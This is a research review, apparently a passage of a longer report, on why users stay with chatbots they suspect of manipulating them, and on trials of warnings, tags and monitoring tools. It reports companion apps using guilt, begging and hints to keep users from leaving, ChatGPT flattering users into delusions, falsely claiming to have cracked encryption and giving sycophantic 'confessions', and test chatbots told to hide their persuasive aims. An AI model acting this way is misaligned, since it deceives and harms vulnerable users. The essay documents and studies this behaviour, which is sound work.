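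But people can say they cross-check even if they did it only once last month. In the chat logs that Biswas and Lin studied, users didn't challenge a checkable answer in most of their replies, though they may have checked it elsewhere.

People may also be poor at checking. Only 20% of AP-NORC's respondents said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. In the survey for Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but they got 49% right when judging whether 12 statements about it were accurate, about what guessing would produce. Someone who knows little about how AI works can still catch a wrong train time, but may not know which kinds of answer most need checking.

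Checking facts is a weaker defence against steering than against mistakes. The chatbot that promoted sponsored books seldom made demonstrably false claims, so a reader who checked its description of a thriller might have found nothing wrong. To discover the slant, she would have had to check whether the books it discouraged were better than it made them sound. Of the users Elon surveyed, 46% said they compared answers from several models, which could reveal a slant only if the models do not share it.

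### People who feel manipulated

In the Elon survey, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated while using AI. Researchers asked only users this question, so the figure excludes people who felt manipulated and gave up AI for good. Most of the 22% had presumably kept using some chatbot, so this is the closest these polls come to counting people who felt manipulated but continued to use AI.

It is still loose, because users might have meant a sales pitch, flattery or a chatbot that kept arguing. The published totals also do not show what these users did next. Because 22% and 73% add up to less than 100%, it is possible that none of them follow AI's recommendations.

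According to Rainie and Anderson, 51% of users had abandoned a particular chatbot because it performed poorly or gave inaccurate answers. People can apparently act on a fault when they can see it and have an alternative.

For a 2021 paper, *"I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it"*, Kerstin Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues asked 406 people more detailed questions about dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interests. Respondents generally knew that such designs could influence them, but the researchers concluded that this awareness did not equip them to resist. Many, especially younger people, recognised that a design was manipulative but were unsure what harm it could do them. They had taken the first of the four steps towards protecting themselves, noticing the influence, but not the second, judging it harmful. A survey like this is better evidence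 of what people notice than of how they behave when they encounter a dark pattern, such as a countdown clock on a hotel booking.

A conversation gives users fewer visible signs of manipulation than a web page does. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Yike Shi and colleagues asked 34 people to compare manipulative and neutral chatbot replies. Participants often recognised the manipulation from cues such as exaggerated agreement, slanted framing or intrusive questions, but they sometimes took the same behaviour for ordinary help. They also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user. Someone who blames herself for asking a leading question has little reason to change chatbots. People at home probably notice less manipulation than the participants did, because they have no neutral reply for comparison.

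### Objecting and giving in

Some people object to a practice but carry on because they think resistance is futile. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this digital resignation in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019). They were writing about personal data, which people want to control but feel they can't. In a survey they published with Michael Hennessy in 2015, 58% of Americans agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little control.

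A company can mistake resignation for consent, because resigned users click "accept" like everyone else. Draper and Turow argue that resignation is a reasonable response to people's situation, and that companies encourage it, for example with privacy policies few people can follow.

A resigned user may be wrong to think there is no good alternative, unlike a user who really has none. If the man with the phone contract assumes that every chat assistant takes commissions, he won't look for one that doesn't, even if it exists. Another warning about commissions would only confirm his view. He needs evidence that leaving would get him something better. The AI polls do not measure resignation directly. Quinnipiac found that 76% of adults think businesses are not open enough about their use of AI, but people can think that and still expect things to improve.

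### The price of leaving alone

People may also stay because everyone else does. In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). The students had reason to answer honestly, because the researchers said they would select some of them for a real study and pay a randomly drawn amount to those who had asked for that much or less.

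The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept theirs. The average for TikTok was $55. It fell to $39 when users were asked to assume that all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, students decided whether all participants, including themselves, should deactivate together. TikTok users would have paid an average of $24 to make that happen.

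The figures of $55 and $24 are compatible, and together they show how a student values being the only one without TikTok. If she values a campus where nobody uses TikTok at $0 and would pay $24 to reach it, she values her present situation, in which she and everyone else use TikTok, at −$24. She would also need $55 to leave alone, so she values being the only one without TikTok at $55 less, or −$79. She stays because a loss of $24 is smaller than a loss of $79.

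| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| The student uses it and so do the others | −$24 | −$6 |
| The others use it and the student does not | −$79 | −$53 |

An economist who knew only the $55 would conclude that TikTok makes her better off. Bursztyn and colleagues call her position a product market trap. She can be caught in it without having false beliefs or weak self-control, and telling her more about TikTok would not get her out.

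These are averages, and many students were not trapped. When no payment was involved, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users wanted everyone to leave. The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, which people can ignore without being left out. Users of those apps wanted to keep them even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up, so the questions do not seem to bias people towards negative answers.

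The TikTok result is less certain than the averages suggest. Only 33% of its users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, compared with 57% for Instagram. That 33% is little more than half the share who wanted TikTok gone from campus, so some may have wanted only a four-week break with their friends. The joint deactivation also never took place, because the researchers could not recruit two thirds of the students at any university, and participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of it at only 45%. Many users declined to take part, and those who agreed may have been the least attached.

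When students who would prefer a world without the platform explained why they still used it, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users mentioned a fear of missing out. A company can exploit this fear. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm can raise demand by making life worse for people without its product instead of by improving the product.

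### Use that people would rather cut

Among the same reluctant users, 33% of those on TikTok and 11% of those on Instagram mentioned addiction, while 31% on TikTok and 21% on Instagram mentioned entertainment. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) measure how much use comes from weak self-control. For their experiment, they recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

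Some participants could set daily time limits that took effect the next day. In this group, 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. A person with perfect self-control would pay nothing for a tool that blocks her own phone, because she could just put it down.

In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. This suggests that use is partly habit, and that using an app less now makes it easier to use it less later.

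Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 48 minutes a day less, a 31% drop, if they had no self-control problems. That is more than twice the drop that the time limits produced. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the effect varied widely between participants. Weak self-control added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

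The volunteers came through Facebook advertisements and were not typical Americans, although adjusting for their demographics raised the estimate. The researchers had also guided them through setting the limits, and expect that fewer people would have used the tool without that help. People underestimated how much they would use the apps, so some of those who most need a limit may not ask for one.

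People can spend too long on an app and still benefit from it. The researchers put the loss from overuse at only $4.62 per person over three weeks, and other estimates suggest that people get far more than that from social media. But those estimates do not include the loss to people who stay away, which Bursztyn and colleagues tried to measure.

The experiment also does not show that participants felt manipulated. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that are merely engaging from addictive ones, which users would refuse if they could choose in advance. An endless feed could be either, depending on the user. They also cite a March 2026 case in which a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages.

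### Whether chatbots lock people in

Chatbots should be easier to leave than Instagram, because a user who switches to a rival chatbot does not leave her friends behind. Many people already have an alternative, since 41% of all adults in the Elon survey used at least two chatbots.

A chatbot accumulates a history of its user. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes assistants that may remember someone's medical history, emotional patterns and worries about work for years. The user may not have chosen to build this record. Columbia Journalism Review reports a study in which the system created 96% of the stored memories without an explicit request from the user.

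A user's history with an assistant can make its answers more useful, which is a good reason to stay. The history can also make the assistant's steering more effective, because a company that knows what someone worries about knows which advertisement to show him. A user may therefore find a chatbot harder to leave as it becomes better at manipulating him.

Companies trying to win customers from a rival have a reason to lower this barrier. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* describes Google tools that let people import memories and conversations from other chatbots into Gemini. In the earlier example, a man who put the effort of switching at £60 had reason to put up with slanted advice that cost him nearly £5 a month for a year. If an import tool cut that effort to £12, the most he would have reason to put up with would fall to £1 a month. The tool would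 not help if he thought the rival's advice was just as slanted, and using it would give a second company his history.

Habits are harder to move, and some make people dependent on AI in general. In the Elon survey, 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Someone who has stopped writing her own letters can change chatbots in an afternoon, but may find it hard to do without one. Users of companion apps can also grow attached to the character they talk to, which makes it harder to leave.

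Chatbots could also create a collective trap, even though they don't connect their users to one another. The calculation for TikTok requires only that other people's use makes abstaining worse. If a teacher grades essays against one another and most of the class uses AI, a student who distrusts it may do better by using it too, even if she would prefer that nobody used it.

Researchers could adapt Bursztyn and colleagues' method to measure what ties users to chatbots. They could ask users how much they would need to be paid to switch to an equally good chatbot with an empty memory, then ask again with their whole history transferred. The difference between the two amounts would show how much users value that history. Asking students what they would pay for their whole class to give up AI for a term would show whether they are in a collective trap like the one TikTok users are in.

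## Records and case reports from AI companions and chatbots

Offers of payment measure how much people would lose by leaving. Many chatbot users say goodbye before they leave, so their conversations can show an attempt to leave as it happens.

### Companion apps that respond to a goodbye

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues first searched three collections of chatbot conversations for farewells such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore detect when a user is about to leave, and a company that earns more the longer people stay has a reason to respond.

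The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, after which the researchers sent a scripted goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out" and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. (The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but only the replies came from real products.)

Two authors checked every reply for emotional manipulation and found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The manipulative replies appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship. The audit can't show whether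 the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

The researchers measured the effect by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a goodbye to an imaginary app and the app's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

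| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

The hint kept people for an average of 82 seconds longer than the neutral reply. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages sent, from a baseline close to zero. Sending another message also doesn't mean that someone has decided to stay. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving. One user wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", which counted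 as more engagement than closing the window without replying.

Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity partly explained why people stayed longer and sent more messages after the hint. Anger partly explained the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which may be because angry people sent a quick complaint and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. The hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

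People gave these ratings after they had finished chatting, so some may have inferred that they were curious from having stayed. The result for guilt may not hold for real companions, since few people feel they owe much to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago.

The tactics differed sharply in the ill will they caused. Begging and pretended restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved a lawsuit. The hint, which held people longest, had no significant effect on any of these. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they seem to have noticed the tactic but not minded it much. Fear of losing customers may therefore discourage a company from clumsy manipulation but not from the kind that works best. The comparison may slightly understate the ill will the hint caused, because the neutral reply was a curt "Okay.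 That's all for now", which could itself have put people off.

### Protests at the loss of GPT-4o

A companion that someone has talked to for months can be harder to give up than Jessie. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature.

The largest protest of this kind was over GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that many people used as a companion. The model was known to flatter users, and *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) notes that OpenAI, which made it, was among the critics of its sycophancy. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users who protested under the tag #keep4o called the newer models "cold" and "soulless", and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI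 retired the model in February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest against GPT-4o's removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% dependence on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% both. Some people had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Others objected to losing the choice: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had thought of the model as a friend: "I cried all morning."

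A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described users' experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share discussed OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Many protesters, then, distrusted the company that made the model they wanted back.

GPT-5 was available in the same app, so a simple lack of alternatives does not explain the protest. Attachment and the effort people had put into making GPT-4o work for them each explain part of it. But the posts do not show that protesters felt manipulated. Like some participants in the sycophancy experiments, they may have thought they deserved GPT-4o's kind replies. A collection of protest posts also leaves out people who switched to GPT-5 without complaint.

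*Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, a company may have trouble removing a model it finds harmful, because the people most affected by it will be those who most want to keep it.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is telling the truth

The protesters wanted more of a chatbot they liked. Other users seriously doubted what a chatbot was telling them and raised those doubts with the same chatbot.

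The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 discussing a supposed mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. The New York Times obtained the whole conversation, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's account. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times. On the first night, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he wanted proof, it falsely claimed to have cracked an encryption standard. When the experts he wrote to didn't answer, it told him his findings were too serious for them to respond to.

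At first, Brooks doubted his own judgement more than ChatGPT's honesty. He was consulting it as an expert, so these early checks are not suspicion in the sense used here. Later he asked whether the whole thing could be a hallucination. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) says that Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe, both came to suspect sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

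Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter, kept relying on ChatGPT even after it admitted misleading her. It had told her that she would meet her soulmate on a beach on 27 April 2025. She had repeatedly asked whether its claims were real, and it had said they were. When nobody came, it apologised and said that what it had led her to believe was "actually not true". Then it resumed the character it had been playing and told her that the soulmate was not ready. A month later, she went to a bookshop for a second meeting.

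Small told Bond that she was "so invested in this life", which by then included a promised wife and a career in Hollywood. Like a scam victim who pays a second fee, she would have had to give up a large hope to stop. The second failure ended her belief. She still uses chatbots for other things, but when she feels one drawing her in, she makes it go back to what she calls "assistant mode".

Going back to a chatbot can be far more dangerous. Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI, came to believe that ChatGPT was God and attempted suicide. Ars Technica (2026) reports that, according to his chat logs, ChatGPT persisted even after he said he was worried that he was delusional. It also reports that he logged back in days after nearly dying. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o drove him deeper into his delusions. The complaint gives one side's account,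 which no court has yet tested.

### Why the answer settles nothing

All these users raised their doubts with the system they had reason to distrust. Its answer could have settled the matter only if it depended on the truth. Suppose Brooks gave his formula a 50% chance of working, and ChatGPT would call it sound 95% of the time if it worked and 90% of the time if it did not. One reassurance should then have raised his confidence to only 51%.

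Repeating the question makes the error worse. If Brooks had treated 50 such reassurances as independent, his confidence would have reached 94%. But they all came from the same model in the same conversation. After 49 replies describing the formula as revolutionary, the next would probably do the same whether or not the formula worked.

A chatbot's confession is no more reliable. When Torres confronted ChatGPT, it replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry", according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*. It also claimed to have done the same to 12 other people. Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* reports that it told Torres he was the first to survive and demand reform. The Stanford researcher Jared Moore said it was "still being sycophantic". It agreed with Torres's accusation of manipulation and gave him another special role.

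Brooks stopped believing in the discovery when he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Gemini was better placed to judge because it had not taken part in the conversation. When the Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of Brooks's chat and asked them to continue it, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had.

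A second opinion therefore needs to come from outside the conversation, and switching to another company's chatbot does not guarantee that. Opening a new chat may not either. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who reviewed the transcript, pointed out that ChatGPT's memory can carry earlier conversations into a new one. People asked for a second opinion can also lose their independence. Brooks's best friend read his messages about the discovery, told him "You might be onto something!" and got drawn into the delusion himself.

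### What chat logs add, and whom they miss

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, looked for patterns in the chat logs of 19 users, which contained 391,562 messages. They had a language model label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, a broad category that includes simply summarising what the user had said. The model's labels matched the majority judgment of human readers 78% of the time, so the percentages are rough.

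In one log, the user cited articles and the views of people they knew as evidence against the chatbot's claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A user who believes such a story can see an outsider's objection as part of the cover-up.

Some users suspected the company but not the chatbot. One told it, "I'm going to stop paying the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". Another noticed the chatbot's lies but stayed with it out of loyalty, saying that it hadn't known it was lying and that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

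Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Affection from the chatbot may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to turn the conversation to romance. It is similarly hard to tell how much the chatbot contributes to users' delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that a user's beliefs might have developed in a similar way whatever the chatbot said, and that contradicting a delusion often fails.

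*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. It recorded compulsive use in 13% of the accounts and loss of insight in 40.5%, which roughly means that the person could no longer see that something was wrong with their thinking. People who had lost insight may have noticed the manipulation early on but later stopped suspecting it, in which case they were no longer staying in spite of their suspicions.

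These records cannot show how often reassurance misleads people. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, partly through a support group called the Human Line Project, and left out logs without signs of delusion. Journalists and lawyers also look for serious cases. Suppose a thousand people asked a chatbot whether it was flattering them, and 990 got a sensible answer or stopped using it. The published cases would come from the other ten. The Human Line Project had recorded almost 300 cases by late 2025, when ChatGPT alone had hundreds of millions of users. We cannot calculate a rate from that number because nobody knows how many cases go unreported or how many users ever have such doubts.

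### Simulated users and simulated doubts

Simulations avoid this selection, but they use modelled users instead of real people. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who is undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, she voices an opinion, and there are two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. The chatbot either reports one of them at random or flatters her by picking, or inventing, whatever best supports what she just said. She then updates her belief by the rules of probability. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery and counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

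A user who did not know about flattery reached that point in half of the conversations if the chatbot always flattered her. One who knew that it might flatter her reached it much less often. But if the chatbot flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds, she was still at greater risk than with an impartial one. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and she discounted it. Limiting the chatbot to true statements helped the user who did not know about flattery but made things worse for the one who did, probably because selective truths are harder to spot than inventions.

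The paper's title makes the danger to a warned user sound larger than it is. If she starts out undecided and understands how such chatbots behave, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of flattery she thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny rate matters with a billion users. Still, Brooks was not much like this user, and most of the harm in real cases probably comes from people reasoning less well than she does.

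The simulated user also never asks the chatbot whether it is flattering her. Other simulations rule out such challenges. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) used a language model to play users with delusions and instructed it never to push back on what the chatbot said about itself, so the study tests what happens to someone who has stopped doubting.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, studied a case closer to that of a user with doubts. In late 2025, they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from an invented man who moves from ordinary worries about online tracking towards psychosis. By day 12, he wonders whether algorithms are shaping his colleagues' opinions. He suspects almost everyone, yet on day 7 he tells the chatbot he trusts its "judgment and objectivity". Four psychology students rated the replies. The table covers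 eight of the models, and their makers have all released newer ones since.

| Model | First treated his ideas as a possible mental health problem | Days on which it advised him to step away from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
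| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem but kept presenting themselves as the man's helper. He still relied on a chatbot for reassurance, even though chatbots had become part of his delusion. Sterna and colleagues also criticise Claude Haiku 4.5, the first to intervene, for telling him to step away on day 3, when he had reported little more than a bad night and a fear that his devices were watching him. A real person might have taken that advice, or felt rejected and found a more agreeable chatbot, but the man's messages were scripted and continued regardless.

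## Trials of warnings and other defences against manipulative AI

A user who asks a manipulative chatbot whether it is telling the truth must rely on the source he doubts. In 2026, several research teams tested warnings from outside the conversation. Some cut a chatbot's influence by about half or more, although earlier notices, such as "Sponsored" labels on books, had made no significant difference.

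### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. They presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy and instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that persuasion was its goal.

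One group saw no notice. A second saw a card and a banner with the European Union's label for AI-generated content. A third saw the same card and banner, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label, but by only 6.3 points among people who had read the instructions.

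The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one with no label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label. The trial was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

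People in all three groups had reason to think that a campaign was behind the chatbot. Reading the quoted instructions still halved its influence, so having a general idea of who is behind a chatbot seems to protect people less than seeing its instructions. Those who read the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose such instructions voluntarily.

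The remaining 6.3 points do not necessarily mean the card failed. It ended the concealment, and the chatbot was instructed to rely on evidence, so some people may have weighed its arguments and found them good. Some of the influence that disappeared may also have been sound information that people dismissed because of its source. The trial cannot show how often either happened.

A much vaguer warning did about as well in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Before a political conversation, the researchers warned people that chatbots "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". They explained that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, but did not say that anyone had done so here. On average, warnings reduced the change in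 people's views by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%).

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. Knowing this made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall, so they apparently did not make people distrust everything a chatbot says.

These results look much better than those of the warnings about flattery, which barely changed how right people thought they were in their own quarrels. The subject may explain the difference. People lose nothing by rejecting a machine's argument about housing policy, but to reject its reassurance about a quarrel, they have to consider that they were at fault.

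### Tags on manipulative replies

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that warns people during the conversation. They tested it on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

About half of the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

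People without the tags moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with them moved 3.3 points. That is a reduction of 78%, with a margin of error from about 50% to 100%. Part of the remaining 3.3 points may be unrelated to the chatbot, because participants discussed statements they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer the same question again.

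The tags may have looked more effective than they would be elsewhere, because the chatbot was instructed to back off when a user resisted. If the tags encouraged people to argue, the chatbot would then have put less pressure on them. A company's sales assistant might try another tactic instead.

The tags lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice. Ratings of how ethical it was fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and belief in its good intentions fell by 0.84. Intention to act on its advice fell by only 0.52, as did ratings of how capable it was. Some people may have thought the chatbot was dishonest but still competent enough to be useful. The question about intention was also easy to agree with, since it asked only whether they planned to act on at least some of the advice, and a manipulative adviser can still make harmless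 suggestions.

Smith and colleagues also classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. In 40.5% of them, the user showed no resistance and moved the conversation on. But the notice appeared only after the third reply, so users sent up to 37% of the messages before seeing any warning. The 40.5% therefore cannot be read as the rate at which people ignored the tags.

When people did resist, they usually disputed the chatbot's advice, and they did this about six times as often as they challenged its motives. People who resisted less moved further towards the harmful belief, but this may only be because those who were harder to persuade argued more.

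The tags may be most useful to people who vaguely suspect manipulation. In interviews about an early version, one person said "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". With the tags, that person had a name for the feeling. People who had already recognised the manipulation had less reason to look at the tags.

### Alerts from a separate program

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that had to infer the chatbot's plans from the conversation, whereas DISARM had access to them. The tool appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects a dark pattern.

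In the trial, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a presentation about social media. The script included ten manipulative replies, each followed by a choice. For example, the chatbot praised one hotel warmly and described another in a single plain sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more. Participants could look up both hotels.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. Two groups read a briefing on dark patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write an example. In two other groups, the dog barked during the conversation and asked a question about the reply. One of these could dismiss the question, while the other had to type an answer before going on.

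The compulsory answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes users answer or decide something before they can continue. In some earlier experiments, cognitive forcing had made people less likely to accept wrong advice from AI in single decisions, but it had failed in other experiments. Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected alerts with a compulsory answer to protect people best.

| Defence | Followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative replies that users flagged |
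|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert with a compulsory answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the alert that users could dismiss reduced compliance significantly. Without a defence, 50% of people chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this alert.

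The researchers suggest that writing an answer may have used up attention people needed to judge the reply, or led them to talk themselves into the advice. They tested neither explanation, and the difference between the two kinds of alert could be due to chance, so the compulsory answer may have done no harm. The briefings also reduced compliance by about 12 points, but groups of 30 are often too small to confirm an effect of that size. Orchinik and Rand's larger experiments are a better guide to whether an advance warning can work.

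No group used an honest chatbot, so the trial does not show how much of the steering's effect the alerts removed. If people would have accepted half of the suggestions without steering, the steering raised compliance by about 22 percentage points and the alert removed 18 of them. If people would have accepted fewer, the alert removed a smaller share of the effect.

The alerts changed choices without making people report more manipulation. Four fifths of all participants flagged no manipulative replies, and those who got the successful alert did not rate manipulation as more present than the control group did. But users have little reason to flag a reply that an alert has just marked, so flagging may be a poor measure of what these participants noticed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say their results rule out only large effects on flagging and awareness.

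Flattery was especially hard to resist. People followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it and flagged only 4% of the flattering replies. They more often flagged replies in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them.

### Why some warnings worked and others failed

The table compares these warnings with the "Sponsored" labels.

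| Warning | What it disclosed | When it appeared | What researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | That the chatbot was AI | Before and during the chat | Change in attitude | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Chatbot's instructions | Its position, method and concealment | Before the chat | Change in attitude | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| DISARM | Tactics and hidden aim | From the third reply | Change in belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
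| AI Watchdog's dismissible alert | Suspected dark pattern | After suspect replies | Steered choices | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| "Sponsored" labels and warning | Which books the chatbot promoted | Before and during the chat | Choice of a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% |

The successful warnings revealed more about how the chatbot was influencing people than the "Sponsored" labels, which marked only the promoted books. The quoted instructions showed that the whole conversation was an argument for one side, and DISARM's tags marked the phrases that applied pressure.

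Timing explains less of the difference, since warnings worked both before and during conversations, and the "Sponsored" labels were on screen while people chose. Who gives the warning may matter, because the successful warnings came from outside the chatbot, while the labels were part of the shop. Experiments with human advisers had also found that people feel less pressure to comply when an outsider makes the disclosure than when the adviser does. But none of the chatbot trials varied who gave the warning.

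The measures also differ. A rating on a 100-point scale can record a small change of mind, but a choice changes only if another option becomes more attractive than the original one. Suppose a reader rates the sponsored book 80 after the chatbot's praise and the next best book 60. If a label lowers her rating of the sponsored book to 70, she still chooses it, and an experiment that measures only choices records no effect.

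It also helps if a suspicious user can find out what is wrong. Someone who heard the dog bark could check the hotels' ratings and prices, but the readers choosing a book had no comparable way to do so.

The results of the two trials that measured choices may not conflict. The labels' true effect could be a reduction of up to 15 points, and the effect of AI Watchdog's best alert could be as small as 8 points, judging by the published spread of scores.

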